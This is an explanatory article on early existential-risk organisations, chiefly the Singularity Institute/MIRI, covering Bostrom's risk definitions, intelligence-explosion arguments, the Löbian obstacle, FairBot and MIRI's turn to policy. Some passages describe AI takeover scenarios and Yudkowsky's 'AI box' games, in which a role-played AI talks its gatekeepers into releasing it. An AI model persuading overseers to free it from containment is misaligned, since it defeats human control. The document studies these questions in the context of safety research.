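# Early rationalist and effective altruist organisations and their approaches to existential risk

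## What existential risk means, and the communities that took it up

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanently and drastically losing humanity's potential. Between about 2000 and 2015, roughly a dozen groups in the United States, Britain and continental Europe, most with fewer than twenty staff, set out to reduce such risks. They drew many of their workers, readers and donors from two overlapping communities. The rationalist community gathered around the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong to study how to reason and decide better. The effective altruism movement uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good with money and careers. The groups disagreed about many things, most of all how dangerous advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would be and what a small organisation could usefully do about it.

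The field was tiny. Open Philanthropy, a funder then growing out of the charity evaluator GiveWell, surveyed it briefly in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2014). The survey lists seven organisations that worked on worldwide catastrophes in general rather than on one danger such as nuclear war. Together they had a few million dollars a year. The two largest, the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, had about $1.1 million each.

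Scientists had long organised against particular dangers. Veterans of the Manhattan Project started the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945, and in 1957 Bertrand Russell and the physicist Joseph Rotblat began the Pugwash Conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War. *A Brief History of Existential Risk* (Beard and Bronson, 2023) credits Pugwash with vital groundwork for the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. After 2000 a few people began to treat all threats to humanity's future as a single subject, and they needed a definition for it.

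### Existential and global catastrophic risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined existential risk in *Existential Risks* (2002), which classifies risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). A stolen car is personal and endurable, a fatal crash is personal and terminal, genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. Existential risks are both global and terminal, meaning that a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

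"Endurable" is a technical word here, and a rather cold one. Bostrom counted a conventional world war as endurable, and even a Nazi-style regime that lasted a decade, because humanity could eventually recover from either. A nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan fell on the same side of the line. On the other side, a catastrophe can be existential without killing everyone, or indeed anyone. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, distinguished four kinds:

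- Human extinction, before humanity reaches "technological maturity", Bostrom's term for having close to the greatest economic productivity and control over nature that is feasible.
- Permanent stagnation, in which people survive but never reach that point, perhaps because civilisation collapses and does not recover.
- Flawed realisation, in which humanity reaches technological maturity in a way that yields only a small part of the possible value, and nobody can repair the mistake. One example is a rich civilisation of machines that have no conscious experience.
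- Subsequent ruination, in which a good start later goes permanently wrong.

Bostrom acknowledged that the last two kinds depend on a judgement about what makes a future good. Critics find contestable values in the rest of the scheme too. In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, Beard and Torres (2024) trace its emphasis on lost potential to the form of utilitarianism that aims to maximise total well-being, and to transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond the limits of human biology. Most people hold neither view, and Beard and Torres think this narrowed the field's appeal. In 2015, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord instead defined an existential catastrophe as any event that destroys a large fraction of the future's expected value, which leaves open what that value consists of. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, sets out four broad approaches to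 defining the term and finds that extinction alone is too narrow, since analysts worry at least as much about outcomes that are similarly bad but leave survivors.

Global catastrophic risk is a wider term than existential risk. It covers any risk of serious harm on a worldwide scale, whether or not humanity could recover. Bostrom and the astrobiologist Milan Ćirković edited a book on such risks in 2008 and set a rough threshold of 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, according to Seth Baum's (2009) review of the book. The influenza pandemic of 1918 far exceeded that threshold, yet it scarcely shows on a graph of world population over the twentieth century and had no permanent effect on humanity's prospects.

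People never used these terms consistently. Baum told Open Philanthropy in 2013 that some people reserved "existential risk" for the extinction of all humans, while many used "global catastrophic risk" for roughly what Bostrom meant by an existential one. Open Philanthropy defines a global catastrophic risk as one bad enough to worsen humanity's very long-term course, which is also closer to Bostrom's idea than to a threshold of ten million deaths. The distinction still matters when a group decides what to work on. A group that measures risks by deaths has reason to give a good share of its effort to smaller, more common disasters, while one that cares mainly about humanity's potential will focus most on disasters that leave no survivors, or survivors who cannot rebuild.

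### Why tiny reductions in risk seemed worth so much

Bostrom borrowed a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit that compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit believed most people see a greater difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because survivors could have descendants for as long as the Earth stays habitable, which may be another billion years.

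Bostrom's 2013 paper puts numbers on this. Suppose the Earth can support one billion people at a time for one billion years. That makes 10⁹ × 10⁹ = 10¹⁸ years of human life, or 10¹⁶ lives of about a century each. Now suppose that some project lowers the chance of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point. A percentage point is 10⁻², so a millionth of it is 10⁻⁸, and

10¹⁶ lives × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives.

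In expectation, that is, averaging over the possible outcomes in proportion to their probabilities, the project is worth a hundred million lives.

Bostrom regarded 10¹⁶ lives as the conservative figure because it leaves out space settlement and minds that run on computers. Including both gave him a lower bound of 10⁵² lives. He wrote that even if that estimate has only a 1% chance of being right, cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. His inputs multiply out to 10³⁰ lives, so the published comparison is too low by a factor of ten billion. The error doesn't affect his conclusion, which would hold for almost any result from inputs this large.

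The same reasoning favours safety over speed. The Alignment Forum's reference page *Existential risk* quotes Bostrom's earlier calculation that reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth delaying the settlement of space by more than 10 million years. If the stars and galaxies will be usable for billions of years, a delay of 10 million years uses up at most 1% of that time. Bostrom condensed this reasoning into a rule he named "maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an OK outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He offered it as a rule of thumb for people who want to benefit humanity as a whole, and acknowledged that there are other moral ends.

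The dispute is over the assumptions behind this multiplication. Bostrom assumes that lives usually have positive value and that this value adds up, so that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one. He also assumes that a life counts the same whenever someone lives it, and whether or not that person's existence depends on choices people make now. Many philosophers reject this last assumption. Beard and Torres cite the philosopher Jan Narveson, who thought a utilitarian should want existing people to be happy but need not care whether extra happy people come into existence. If future people are left out, the same project protects only the roughly seven billion people alive in 2013, and saves 7 × 10⁹ × 10⁻⁸ = 70 lives in expectation. That may well be worth paying for, but it wouldn't justify reorganising philanthropy.

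A less obvious assumption is that a civilisation that survives the present dangers will last. Carl Shulman, a research associate of the Future of Humanity Institute, raised the point with Open Philanthropy in 2013. The Stern Review, the British government's 2006 report on the economics of climate change, had assumed a 1-in-1,000 chance of extinction every year. At that rate, civilisation would last about a thousand years on average. If the future lasts a thousand years instead of a billion, it contains 10¹⁰ lives instead of 10¹⁶, and the value of the project falls from a hundred million lives to a hundred. Shulman saw reasons to expect the yearly risk to fall, including that humanity will eventually run out of surprising new technologies and that settlements in space would be hard to destroy all at once. He may be right, but the enormous totals depend on a dangerous period being followed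 by a much safer one.

It is also hard to know which projects reduce the risk at all. Nobody can observe a change of one part in a hundred million, or easily rule out that a project made things slightly worse. Open Philanthropy admitted in 2014 that it had no strong understanding of how extra money would reduce the risk. Many people also distrusted the very practice of reasoning from tiny probabilities to huge payoffs, and that distrust later influenced GiveWell's dealings with the field.

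If the risk is large, the case for reducing it need not rely on counting future people. Bostrom reported that people who had studied the question typically put total existential risk at 10–20% this century, though he stressed how subjective those estimates were. Suppose that extinction accounts for ten percentage points of that risk, and that a project could remove one of them. In expectation, the project would save 70 million of the people alive in 2013. Bostrom also mentioned a reason to care about extinction that doesn't involve adding up lives. The philosopher Robert Adams thought people owe some loyalty to the shared project of the human future, a view that supports working on the problem without making everything else look trivial. The case for this work therefore depended heavily on how large the risk was and where it came from.

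### The intelligence explosion

Humanity has survived natural hazards such as asteroids and volcanoes for hundreds of thousands of years, so they are unlikely to cause its extinction in the next hundred. Open Philanthropy made a naive estimate of around one in a million per century, based on the five mass extinctions in about 540 million years of the fossil record, or roughly one every 100 million. It could believe a figure ten or a hundred times higher or lower. Humanity has no such record of surviving new technologies. Bostrom thought the most likely sources of existential risk were biotechnology, machine intelligence and molecular nanotechnology, the hypothetical construction of machines atom by atom.

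The argument that singled out machine intelligence is older than any of the groups. The British statistician I. J. Good made it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He considered a machine that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design one better still, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Good concluded that people would never need to make another invention, provided that the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

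Good's argument has a gap, because a machine may be able to design a better successor without the improvement being large or quick. In a toy model, a machine's ability, *I*, improves at a rate proportional to *I*ᵏ. If *k* is 1, ability grows exponentially, like money at compound interest. If *k* is greater than 1, the percentage growth rate itself rises, and ability becomes infinite in a finite time (in practice, it grows until it meets some physical limit). If *k* is between 0 and 1, ability still grows, but by a smaller percentage each year. The explosion that worried people requires *k* to be above 1, or exponential growth with a very short doubling time. Good's premises do not establish which case is the real one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist and the most persistent advocate of the idea, later tried to make the question precise. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*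 treats it as a question about the returns on reinvested thought, meaning the growth that comes from using intelligence to produce more intelligence, and describes it as an open problem.

By 2000 the idea had reached the public. The *Timeline of AI safety*, a reference wiki, lists the main steps. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge popularised the intelligence explosion in a 1993 essay on the coming "technological singularity", and in 1998 the roboticist Hans Moravec argued that machines could reach human levels of intelligence by 2040. In April 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired*, urging people to stop developing the most dangerous technologies. On 27 July that year, Yudkowsky and two supporters, Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its stated mission was to create a "Friendly, self-improving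 Artificial Intelligence", where "Friendly" means that its goals reliably stay good for humanity.

Some people focused on AI rather than nuclear weapons, which already existed, partly because of how an AI might fail. In 2002 Bostrom imagined people giving a mathematical problem to a superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the best human minds. It turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. It does this because its makers gave it the wrong goal, not out of malice, and by the time they find out, it is too powerful to stop. If Good was right about how fast machine intelligence could grow, people might not get a second attempt.

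The 2008 book included a chapter by Yudkowsky on AI. According to Baum's review, the chapter's message was that AI might eventually destroy humanity or, if Friendly, protect it from every other global catastrophic risk. People who accepted this had reason to put AI ahead of the other risks, because a Friendly AI would help with plagues and wars, while solving those problems would not save humanity from an unfriendly one. This conclusion depends on a single system becoming powerful enough to determine how every other risk turns out, so any doubt about an intelligence explosion is also a doubt about the conclusion.

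It was also a minority view, even among the few people who had thought about the matter. In 2002 Bostrom listed ways humanity might come to a sudden end, in rough order of probability. He ranked badly programmed superintelligence fourth, behind deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a computer simulation in which humanity might be living. He meant the order only as a starting point for discussion, but it shows how unsettled the priorities were.

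### Two communities

The first people to take these arguments seriously were mostly transhumanists, who had met over the internet in the late 1980s and the 1990s. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson all wrote on the Extropians mailing list, one of their main meeting places. Beard and Torres explain that this optimistic group came to study catastrophe because the technologies they hoped would lengthen life and enhance the mind could also do irreversible damage, and because the better they thought the future could be, the more there was to lose.

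Hanson started Overcoming Bias in November 2006 as a blog about systematic errors in people's judgement. Yudkowsky became its most prolific contributor, writing a long series of essays that became known as the Sequences. In 2009 those essays formed the basis of LessWrong, a site where members could publish their own posts and vote on other people's. Members understood rationality as two skills, forming true beliefs and acting so as to achieve one's aims. Yudkowsky saw a connection between cognitive bias and superintelligent machines. The case for worrying about AI was long and abstract, with no precedent to check it against, and he hoped that people with better habits of thought would judge it on its merits. From 2010 to 2015 he also published *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a very long piece of fan fiction, and in a 2013 survey a quarter of LessWrong's users reported that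 they had found the site through it.

Effective altruism began with charity. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, who had worked together at a hedge fund, founded GiveWell in 2007 to find out which charities could show that their programmes worked. In Oxford in 2009, the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to highly effective charities. Ord was persuaded by the philosopher Peter Singer's argument that a person far away has as strong a claim to our help as a child drowning in front of us. In 2011 MacAskill and Benjamin Todd founded 80,000 Hours, which advises people on how to do good with their careers and is named after the number of hours in a working life. The same year, the two Oxford groups set up a joint parent body, the Centre for Effective Altruism, and "effective altruism" gradually replaced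 "optimal philanthropy" as the movement's name.

At first the movement's main concern was global poverty, and especially cheap ways to fight diseases such as malaria. But its members had also committed themselves to comparing causes, and they came to do so by asking how important, neglected and tractable each problem was. Existential risk rated extremely high on importance, if one accepted Bostrom's calculation, and very high on neglect. Its tractability was harder to judge, because GiveWell had made its name by asking charities for evidence of results, and no trial can test whether a programme prevents an existential catastrophe.

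Beard and Torres name Overcoming Bias among the blogs closely associated with effective altruism, and many people read both literatures. But the two communities had distinct origins, since GiveWell came out of finance and Giving What We Can out of moral philosophy. This difference affected how people argued. Rationalists had often met the case for worrying about AI before they thought much about charity, while effective altruists more often started with poverty and came to worry about AI only after persuasion, if at all. The two communities eventually shared donors as well as readers.

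### The groups

Eight organisations came out of these communities or grew up close to them. Some founding dates depend on what counts as founding. Beard and Torres date the Cambridge centre to 2012, while the *Timeline of AI safety* dates it to 2013. Open Philanthropy's notes from late 2013 describe the centre as still in development, with a board and one employee.

| Group | Founded | Place | Founders | Main idea |
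|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singularity Institute (from 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) | 2000 | Atlanta, later the San Francisco Bay Area | Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins | Make sure that the first self-improving AI is Friendly |
| Future of Humanity Institute | 2005 | Oxford | Nick Bostrom | Study humanity's long-term prospects with the tools of academic philosophy and science |
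| Leverage Research | 2011 | New York, later the San Francisco Bay Area | Geoff Anders | Understand the human mind well enough to make people far better at improving the world |
| Global Catastrophic Risk Institute | 2011 | United States, with staff working remotely | Seth Baum, Tony Barrett | Apply professional risk analysis across all global catastrophic risks |
| Center for Applied Rationality | 2012 | Berkeley | Julia Galef, Anna Salamon, Michael Smith, Andrew Critch | Train capable people to reason better, so that more of them work well on important problems |
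| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | 2012 | Cambridge, England | Huw Price, Martin Rees, Jaan Tallinn | Bring established scientists into the study of extreme technological risks |
| Foundational Research Institute | 2013 | Switzerland, later Berlin and London | Brian Tomasik, with effective altruists in Switzerland | Give priority to s-risks, risks of suffering on an astronomical scale |
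| Future of Life Institute | 2014 | Boston area | Max Tegmark, Jaan Tallinn, Anthony Aguirre, Viktoriya Krakovna, Meia Chita-Tegmark | Use the standing of well-known scientists to steer powerful technologies, AI above all |

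## The Singularity Institute and its turn to the mathematics of Friendly AI

The Singularity Institute originally aimed to build a superhuman AI and only later began warning people about the dangers. Yudkowsky, who co-founded it in 2000 at the age of 20, wanted smarter-than-human AI to arrive as soon as possible because he assumed that a mind more intelligent than ours would also be more moral.

He gave up that assumption sometime between 2000 and 2003, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a reference wiki. He now thought that an AI could be extremely capable and still pursue goals that no person would endorse. The change was gradual. *Creating Friendly AI*, which the institute published in June 2001, already treats an AI's goals as something its designers have to get right. A month later the institute began work on Flare, a programming language meant to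 help people write a superhuman AI, and it did not cancel the project until 2003.

Yudkowsky also tested a common reply to his new worry, that people could simply keep a dangerous AI shut inside a computer. He played the AI in a conversation with a "gatekeeper", whose task was to refuse to let it out. In the first two games, both in 2002, the gatekeeper gave in. Yudkowsky kept the transcripts secret, so outsiders could not see how he had persuaded them. The two gatekeepers were also volunteers from the same small circle, so their decisions are a poor guide to what a trained guard would do.

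The theory of Friendly AI developed around two problems. The first was which goals to give an AI. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky proposed that it should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought better and were more the people they wished they were. The second was how an AI that keeps rewriting itself could keep its goals, whatever they were. Most of the mathematics later came from work on this second problem.

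Until 2004 the institute was in effect Yudkowsky alone. That year it hired an executive director, Tyler Emerson, and in 2005 it moved from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area, where the investor Peter Thiel became an important donor. In May 2006 it held the first Singularity Summit, a one-day conference at Stanford on the future of AI and other technologies, and the Summit became an annual event. From 2006 until early 2013 the institute put most of its effort into outreach. It had mixed views on building AI for longer than its later reputation suggests. In 2008 it helped start OpenCog, led by the institute's director of research, Ben Goertzel. OpenCog was an open project to build an AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system able to do most intellectual work that people do).

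### The 2011 plan

By 2011 the Singularity Institute had a well-known conference and a large online following, but it had produced relatively little research. Its *Strategic Plan* (2011), published in August, set out three strategies: solving open problems in Friendly AI theory, attracting more people and money, and running the organisation better.

The institute planned to draw most of its people and money from the Summit and LessWrong. The Summit drew about 1,000 attendees and had begun to turn a profit, and well-known speakers such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the AI researcher Peter Norvig made it easier to recruit others. LessWrong had more than 100,000 visitors a month and local groups in over 20 cities. The institute planned to recruit supporters there, keep the site active with new essays, and put research problems to its members, who had already made progress on decision theory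 (the study of how an agent should choose). It described the rationality community as a "critical source of funding and talent". LessWrong taught people to judge arguments for themselves, but the institute was also using it to recruit for its own cause. Although the institute published this plan openly, the recruiting gave outsiders a reason to discount the site's enthusiasm for the cause.

The third strategy is a list of things that most charities of any size already have. The institute intended to publish audited accounts, adopt policies on conflicts of interest and whistleblowing, name its board members on its website and give every employee a job description. It wanted a line of credit because payroll and hall rentals sometimes left it short of cash. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* records one likely reason for the new interest in controls, which is that an intern,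 Amy Willey Labenz, discovered in November 2009 that a former contractor had embezzled $118,803.

Luke Muehlhauser, who arrived as an intern in April 2011, put more than 100 hours into the plan and became executive director that November. He started a monthly newsletter in 2012 and later published long reviews of what had and hadn't worked. By early 2013 the institute judged that it had largely met the plan's short-term goals. It had handed rationality training to a new organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality, after trying out two training camps in 2011. It had also sold the Summit. Singularity University, a Silicon Valley business that teaches executives about new technology, had offered to buy the event, and the two sides negotiated from mid-2012 until they closed the deal that December. On 30 January 2013 the Singularity Institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research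 Institute, or MIRI.

### Giving up outreach for mathematics

Without the Summit, MIRI had to decide on its purpose. It spent the first three months of 2013 planning, with advice from more than 20 outsiders, and chose to cut public outreach and concentrate on the mathematics of Friendly AI.

MIRI (2013) explained that it was no longer sure more outreach would achieve much. Two university centres, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, were also starting to do the same work, and MIRI could not match their universities' prestige.

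MIRI still had to decide which research to do. It highly valued strategic research, meaning the study of how technologies will develop and what people can do now to improve the outcome. But it found such work hard to commission. Very few people knew enough to contribute, and newcomers struggled to catch up because most of the existing analysis had not been written down clearly. Strategic papers also rested on assumptions that many academics did not share. Philosophical work on Friendly AI had similar drawbacks, since nobody could yet state a problem such as "how should one extrapolate human values?" precisely enough to make progress on it.

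A well-stated mathematical problem doesn't have these disadvantages. Any mathematician with the right background can understand it quickly and may enjoy working on it, whether or not they care about AI. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, read and commented on a draft of one result within hours of MIRI posting it on its blog. Workshops cost only about $5,000 each. MIRI hoped that the philosophical problems would eventually become mathematical ones, as questions about information had when Claude Shannon founded information theory in 1948.

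These are reasons to think that MIRI could get mathematics done and that academics would notice it, but they do not show that the mathematics would make AI safer. MIRI's experience soon weakened one of them. In the research part of MIRI's *2013 in Review*, Muehlhauser reported that people who approached the problems as ordinary mathematics could work all day on something close to MIRI's concerns and produce nothing of value to Friendly AI. The useful work came from people who already had the larger aim in mind, so the wide appeal of the problems helped MIRI less than it had hoped.

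The effort was also very small. In 2013, 35 researchers attended MIRI's five workshops. Fifteen of them had doctorates, and three held university posts at assistant professor level or above. At the end of the year MIRI had five full-time employees, of whom only Yudkowsky was a researcher. Muehlhauser estimated that MIRI had published about as much progress on Friendly AI in 2013 as in the previous twelve years combined, though he thought Yudkowsky's unpublished work from those years outweighed it. The best researchers he approached often complained that MIRI's work was not formal enough, or took too much effort to understand.

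As MIRI was giving up most of its outreach, it judged in the companion review of that work that talking to strangers about superintelligence at networking events had produced negligible value. Muehlhauser asked new donors and prospective researchers how they had first come across MIRI, and the most common answer was *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's fan fiction. He attributed this to the novel attracting people who want to reason better, whereas a talk on superintelligence attracts people who like futuristic technology. MIRI kept Yudkowsky on salary while he wrote new chapters.

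### The Löbian obstacle

The best-known of the mathematical problems concerns an AI that can build a better version of itself. In a toy model, an agent takes an action only after proving that it is safe. The agent writes its proofs in a formal theory T, which contains ordinary arithmetic and a description of the agent's surroundings. It must decide whether to build a successor that runs faster but uses the same rule and theory.

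The agent cannot work out in advance everything the successor will do. If it could, it would have little need for a successor. So it has to reason in general terms: "My successor will act only when T proves that the action is safe. Whatever T proves is true. So whatever my successor does will be safe." The agent cannot justify the middle step, although the argument sounds unobjectionable.

The formula □φ means "T proves φ", where φ is any statement. For each statement φ about the safety of an action, the agent needs to prove □φ → φ, meaning "if T proves φ, then φ is true". Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, shows that T can prove □φ → φ only if T already proves φ, and in those cases the implication is useless to the agent.

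1. Assume that T proves □φ → φ.
2. Using Gödel's method for making sentences refer to themselves, construct a sentence ψ that amounts to "if T proves this sentence, then φ". In symbols, T proves that ψ is equivalent to □ψ → φ.
3. Suppose that T proves ψ. Then T also proves □ψ, because checking a proof is a mechanical task that T can describe. From ψ and □ψ together, T gets φ. T can follow this whole line of reasoning itself, so T proves □ψ → □φ.
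4. Steps 1 and 3 together give a proof in T of □ψ → φ.
5. But □ψ → φ is equivalent to ψ, so T proves ψ, and hence also □ψ.
6. From □ψ and step 4, T proves φ.

The agent can therefore trust its successor's proof that an action is safe only if it could have proved the same thing itself, so it cannot trust the successor's proofs in general. Adding that general trust to T as an axiom would not help. Let φ be the false statement 0 = 1. If T proved □(0 = 1) → (0 = 1), then by Löb's theorem it would prove 0 = 1, and from that it could prove every other statement. An agent that used T would then approve any action.

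One way round the obstacle is to give the first agent a stronger theory. Let T₁ be T plus the principle that whatever T proves is true. An agent that uses T₁ can approve a successor that uses T. But that successor can approve only a machine with a theory weaker than T, and so on, so each generation trusts less than the one before. A self-improving AI is supposed to do the opposite. Yudkowsky and his collaborator Marcello Herreshoff described the problem in a 2013 paper on "tiling agents", so called because each agent should be able to build another like itself, as one lays identical tiles. The paper includes a construction called the "infinite waterfall", an endless sequence of theories in which each can be used to justify trusting the next. Benja Fallenstein worked on another construction at MIRI's workshop that April. Both are ingenious but rather artificial, and MIRI still regarded the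 problem as open.

A real AI might never meet this obstacle, since people build machines and train successors without proving anything about them, and sensible engineers don't demand certainty. MIRI answered that it was studying a simple case to find out what it did not understand about self-trust. If nobody can explain how an ideal reasoner could trust a copy of itself, people may also be missing something about less ideal reasoners. This is a reasonable motive for research, but the solution to the simple case may not carry over.

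### Probability in place of truth

An agent that reasons with probabilities does not need certainty, so it might escape the difficulty. Four researchers took up this idea at MIRI's first research workshop, in November 2012. They started from a related theorem, published by Alfred Tarski in the 1930s, that a consistent formal language that can express arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences. If it could, somebody could use it to write "this sentence is not true", which would be true exactly when it wasn't.

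The workshop replaced truth with probability. Let P assign a probability to every sentence of a language that contains a symbol for P, so that some sentences are about the probabilities P assigns. Ideally, P would assign probability 1 to every true statement about its own values, but a sentence similar to Tarski's makes this impossible. Let G be the sentence "the probability of G is less than 1". If P gives G probability 1, it must also give probability 1 to the statement "the probability of G is 1", which contradicts G, so G should have probability 0. If P gives G a lower probability, it must give probability 1 to the statement "the probability of G is less than 1", which is G itself, so G should have probability 1.

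The solution is to let the system know its own probabilities to any precision short of perfection. The reflection principle that came out of the workshop requires, for every sentence φ and all rational numbers *a* and *b*, that

if *a* < P(φ) < *b*, then P(*a* < P(φ) < *b*) = 1.

In words, whenever a probability lies strictly between two limits, the system is certain that it does. Applied to G, the principle rules out any probability below 1. If P(G) were 0.9, for example, the system would be certain that P(G) lies between 0.8 and 0.95. It would then be certain that G is true, which contradicts the figure of 0.9. So P(G) is 1. The system is sure that P(G) is greater than 0.99, greater than 0.9999, and so on for every limit below 1, but it is also sure that P(G) is slightly less than 1. It is wrong about this, but by less than any amount one can name, so the paradox does no harm.

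The paper that followed, *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, by Paul Christiano and others, proves that probabilities which obey this principle exist. The proof relies on a fixed-point theorem, which guarantees a solution without providing a way to compute it, so nobody could program a machine to use these probabilities as they stand. The result also didn't settle the problem of self-improvement, though MIRI called the approach one possible path to a solution for tiling agents. It was still surprising as mathematics, and the success of such a small meeting persuaded MIRI to organise its strategy around workshops.

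### Why two FairBots cooperate

Löb's theorem is also helpful in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 2 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets nothing. Each player scores one point more by defecting, whatever the other does, so two players who reason this way get 1 point each when they could have had 2.

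Suppose the players are computer programs that can read each other's code before choosing. Economists and computer scientists had known since the 1980s that a program can safely cooperate with an exact copy of itself. But changing a single character of either program's code ends the cooperation, even if the change makes no difference to how the program behaves.

Patrick LaVictoire and others at MIRI's April 2013 workshop studied a more flexible program called FairBot, which searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. When two FairBots meet, the first will cooperate if it can prove that the second will, which depends on whether the second can prove that the first will. It's natural to expect both searches to fail.

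They don't. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates, and B the statement that the second does. By the way the programs work, A is true exactly when □B is, and B is true exactly when □A is. Now consider the combined statement "A and B":

1. Suppose that T proves "A and B". Then T proves A, and T proves B.
2. Since T proves A, the second FairBot cooperates, so B is true. Since T proves B, the first cooperates, so A is true.
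3. So if T proves "A and B", then "A and B" is true. T can carry out steps 1 and 2 itself, so T proves □(A and B) → (A and B).
4. By Löb's theorem, T therefore proves "A and B".

Each FairBot finds this proof and cooperates. The two programs need not share any code, or even a programming language, as long as both follow the rule. FairBot is hard to exploit because it cooperates only when it has a proof that its opponent will too. That proof is reliable as long as the theory is sound. FairBot finds no such proof against a program that always defects, so it defects.

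FairBot gives up points by cooperating with a program that always cooperates, where defecting would earn 3 points without any risk. LaVictoire and his co-authors designed a second program, PrudentBot, that defects against such an opponent but still cooperates with FairBot and with itself. The work bears on how AI systems that can inspect one another might reach agreements. But it depends on each player having the other's complete code and unlimited time to search for proofs, conditions that neither people nor present AI systems meet.

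### Agent foundations and MIRI's verdict on it

From about 2014 MIRI called this line of work agent foundations. MIRI wanted to find out what it would mean for a machine to reason and choose well, on the view that nobody could build a safe reasoner without first understanding reasoning. Nate Soares, who had taught himself much of the mathematics in 2013 from a reading list on MIRI's website, became the main organiser of this work. He succeeded Muehlhauser as executive director in 2015.

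The most admired result is *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues. Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, which no real reasoner does. For example, someone who has not calculated the trillionth digit of π should give each possible digit a probability of about 10%, even though the answer is fixed. Garrabrant's algorithm sets such probabilities as if they were prices in a market where traders bet on mathematical statements. It chooses prices so that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. Over time its probabilities become sensible, including those about its own future beliefs, which brings it close to the self-trust that the Löbian obstacle seemed to rule out. The algorithm is much too slow for practical problems.

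In 2017 MIRI shifted most of its effort to a new programme that involved more engineering. In 2018 it stopped publishing most results by default, fearing they would help other people build dangerous AI. Soares announced in December 2020 that the programme had largely failed. He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to continue.

Outsiders found the secrecy frustrating. When MIRI (2025) appealed for donations on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader asked it to list its outputs and costs over recent years and say which projects it thought had succeeded. One employee, speaking personally, replied that the agent foundations work had been "a slam dunk at the time" and had supplied many of the ideas people now use to discuss agency in AI. The employee thought a research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing.

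MIRI's official conclusion was bleaker and covered the whole field. Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. In a written statement for a US Senate forum on AI in 2023, Malo Bourgon, who became MIRI's chief executive that year, wrote that after more than a decade of research MIRI considered it a problem "humanity is nowhere near solving". He thought it could be solved in principle, perhaps with several generations of work, but did not expect there to be time.

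MIRI knew its own results better than anyone, and it deserves some credit for candour in reporting its main programme as a failure. Its claim that other researchers were mostly avoiding the central difficulties is less secure. A small group may fail because a problem is nearly impossible or because it chose an unpromising approach, and we cannot tell which from MIRI's record alone. The mathematics of 2013 describes agents that reason by formal proof in a known theory. The AI systems that companies later built are neural networks trained on huge amounts of data, and nobody can write down a theory T that such a network reasons in. Researchers who work directly on neural networks could reply that MIRI's methods were never suited to the machines that now exist.

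### From research to "shut it down"

Yudkowsky made his despair public before MIRI had a new plan. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) recounts that on 1 April 2022, in a post that was ostensibly an April Fool's joke, he announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". The post opened by declaring that humanity was not going to solve alignment, or even try very hard.

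The release of ChatGPT that November gave MIRI a new direction. Its successor, GPT-4, strengthened some staff members' view that dangerous AI was close, but the public and politicians were also far more willing to listen than MIRI had expected. In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in *TIME* magazine for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs. The article was the most viewed page on the magazine's website for a week and prompted questions at a White House briefing, according to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024). MIRI then put policy and communications ahead of research. It thought these efforts were very unlikely to succeed, but more promising than any other plan it knew of. At least one staff member disagreed in print, arguing that research was still what MIRI did best and that evidence from technical work would do more to persuade governments and AI companies.

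MIRI (2024) described its new objective as persuading the major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems, worldwide. It formed a technical governance team to work out how a halt could operate. Some of its followers were surprised. One reader, commenting on a newsletter from MIRI (2024), wondered how Garrabrant and his colleagues would make a living, and whether an organisation that wanted to ban research into machine intelligence could still call itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

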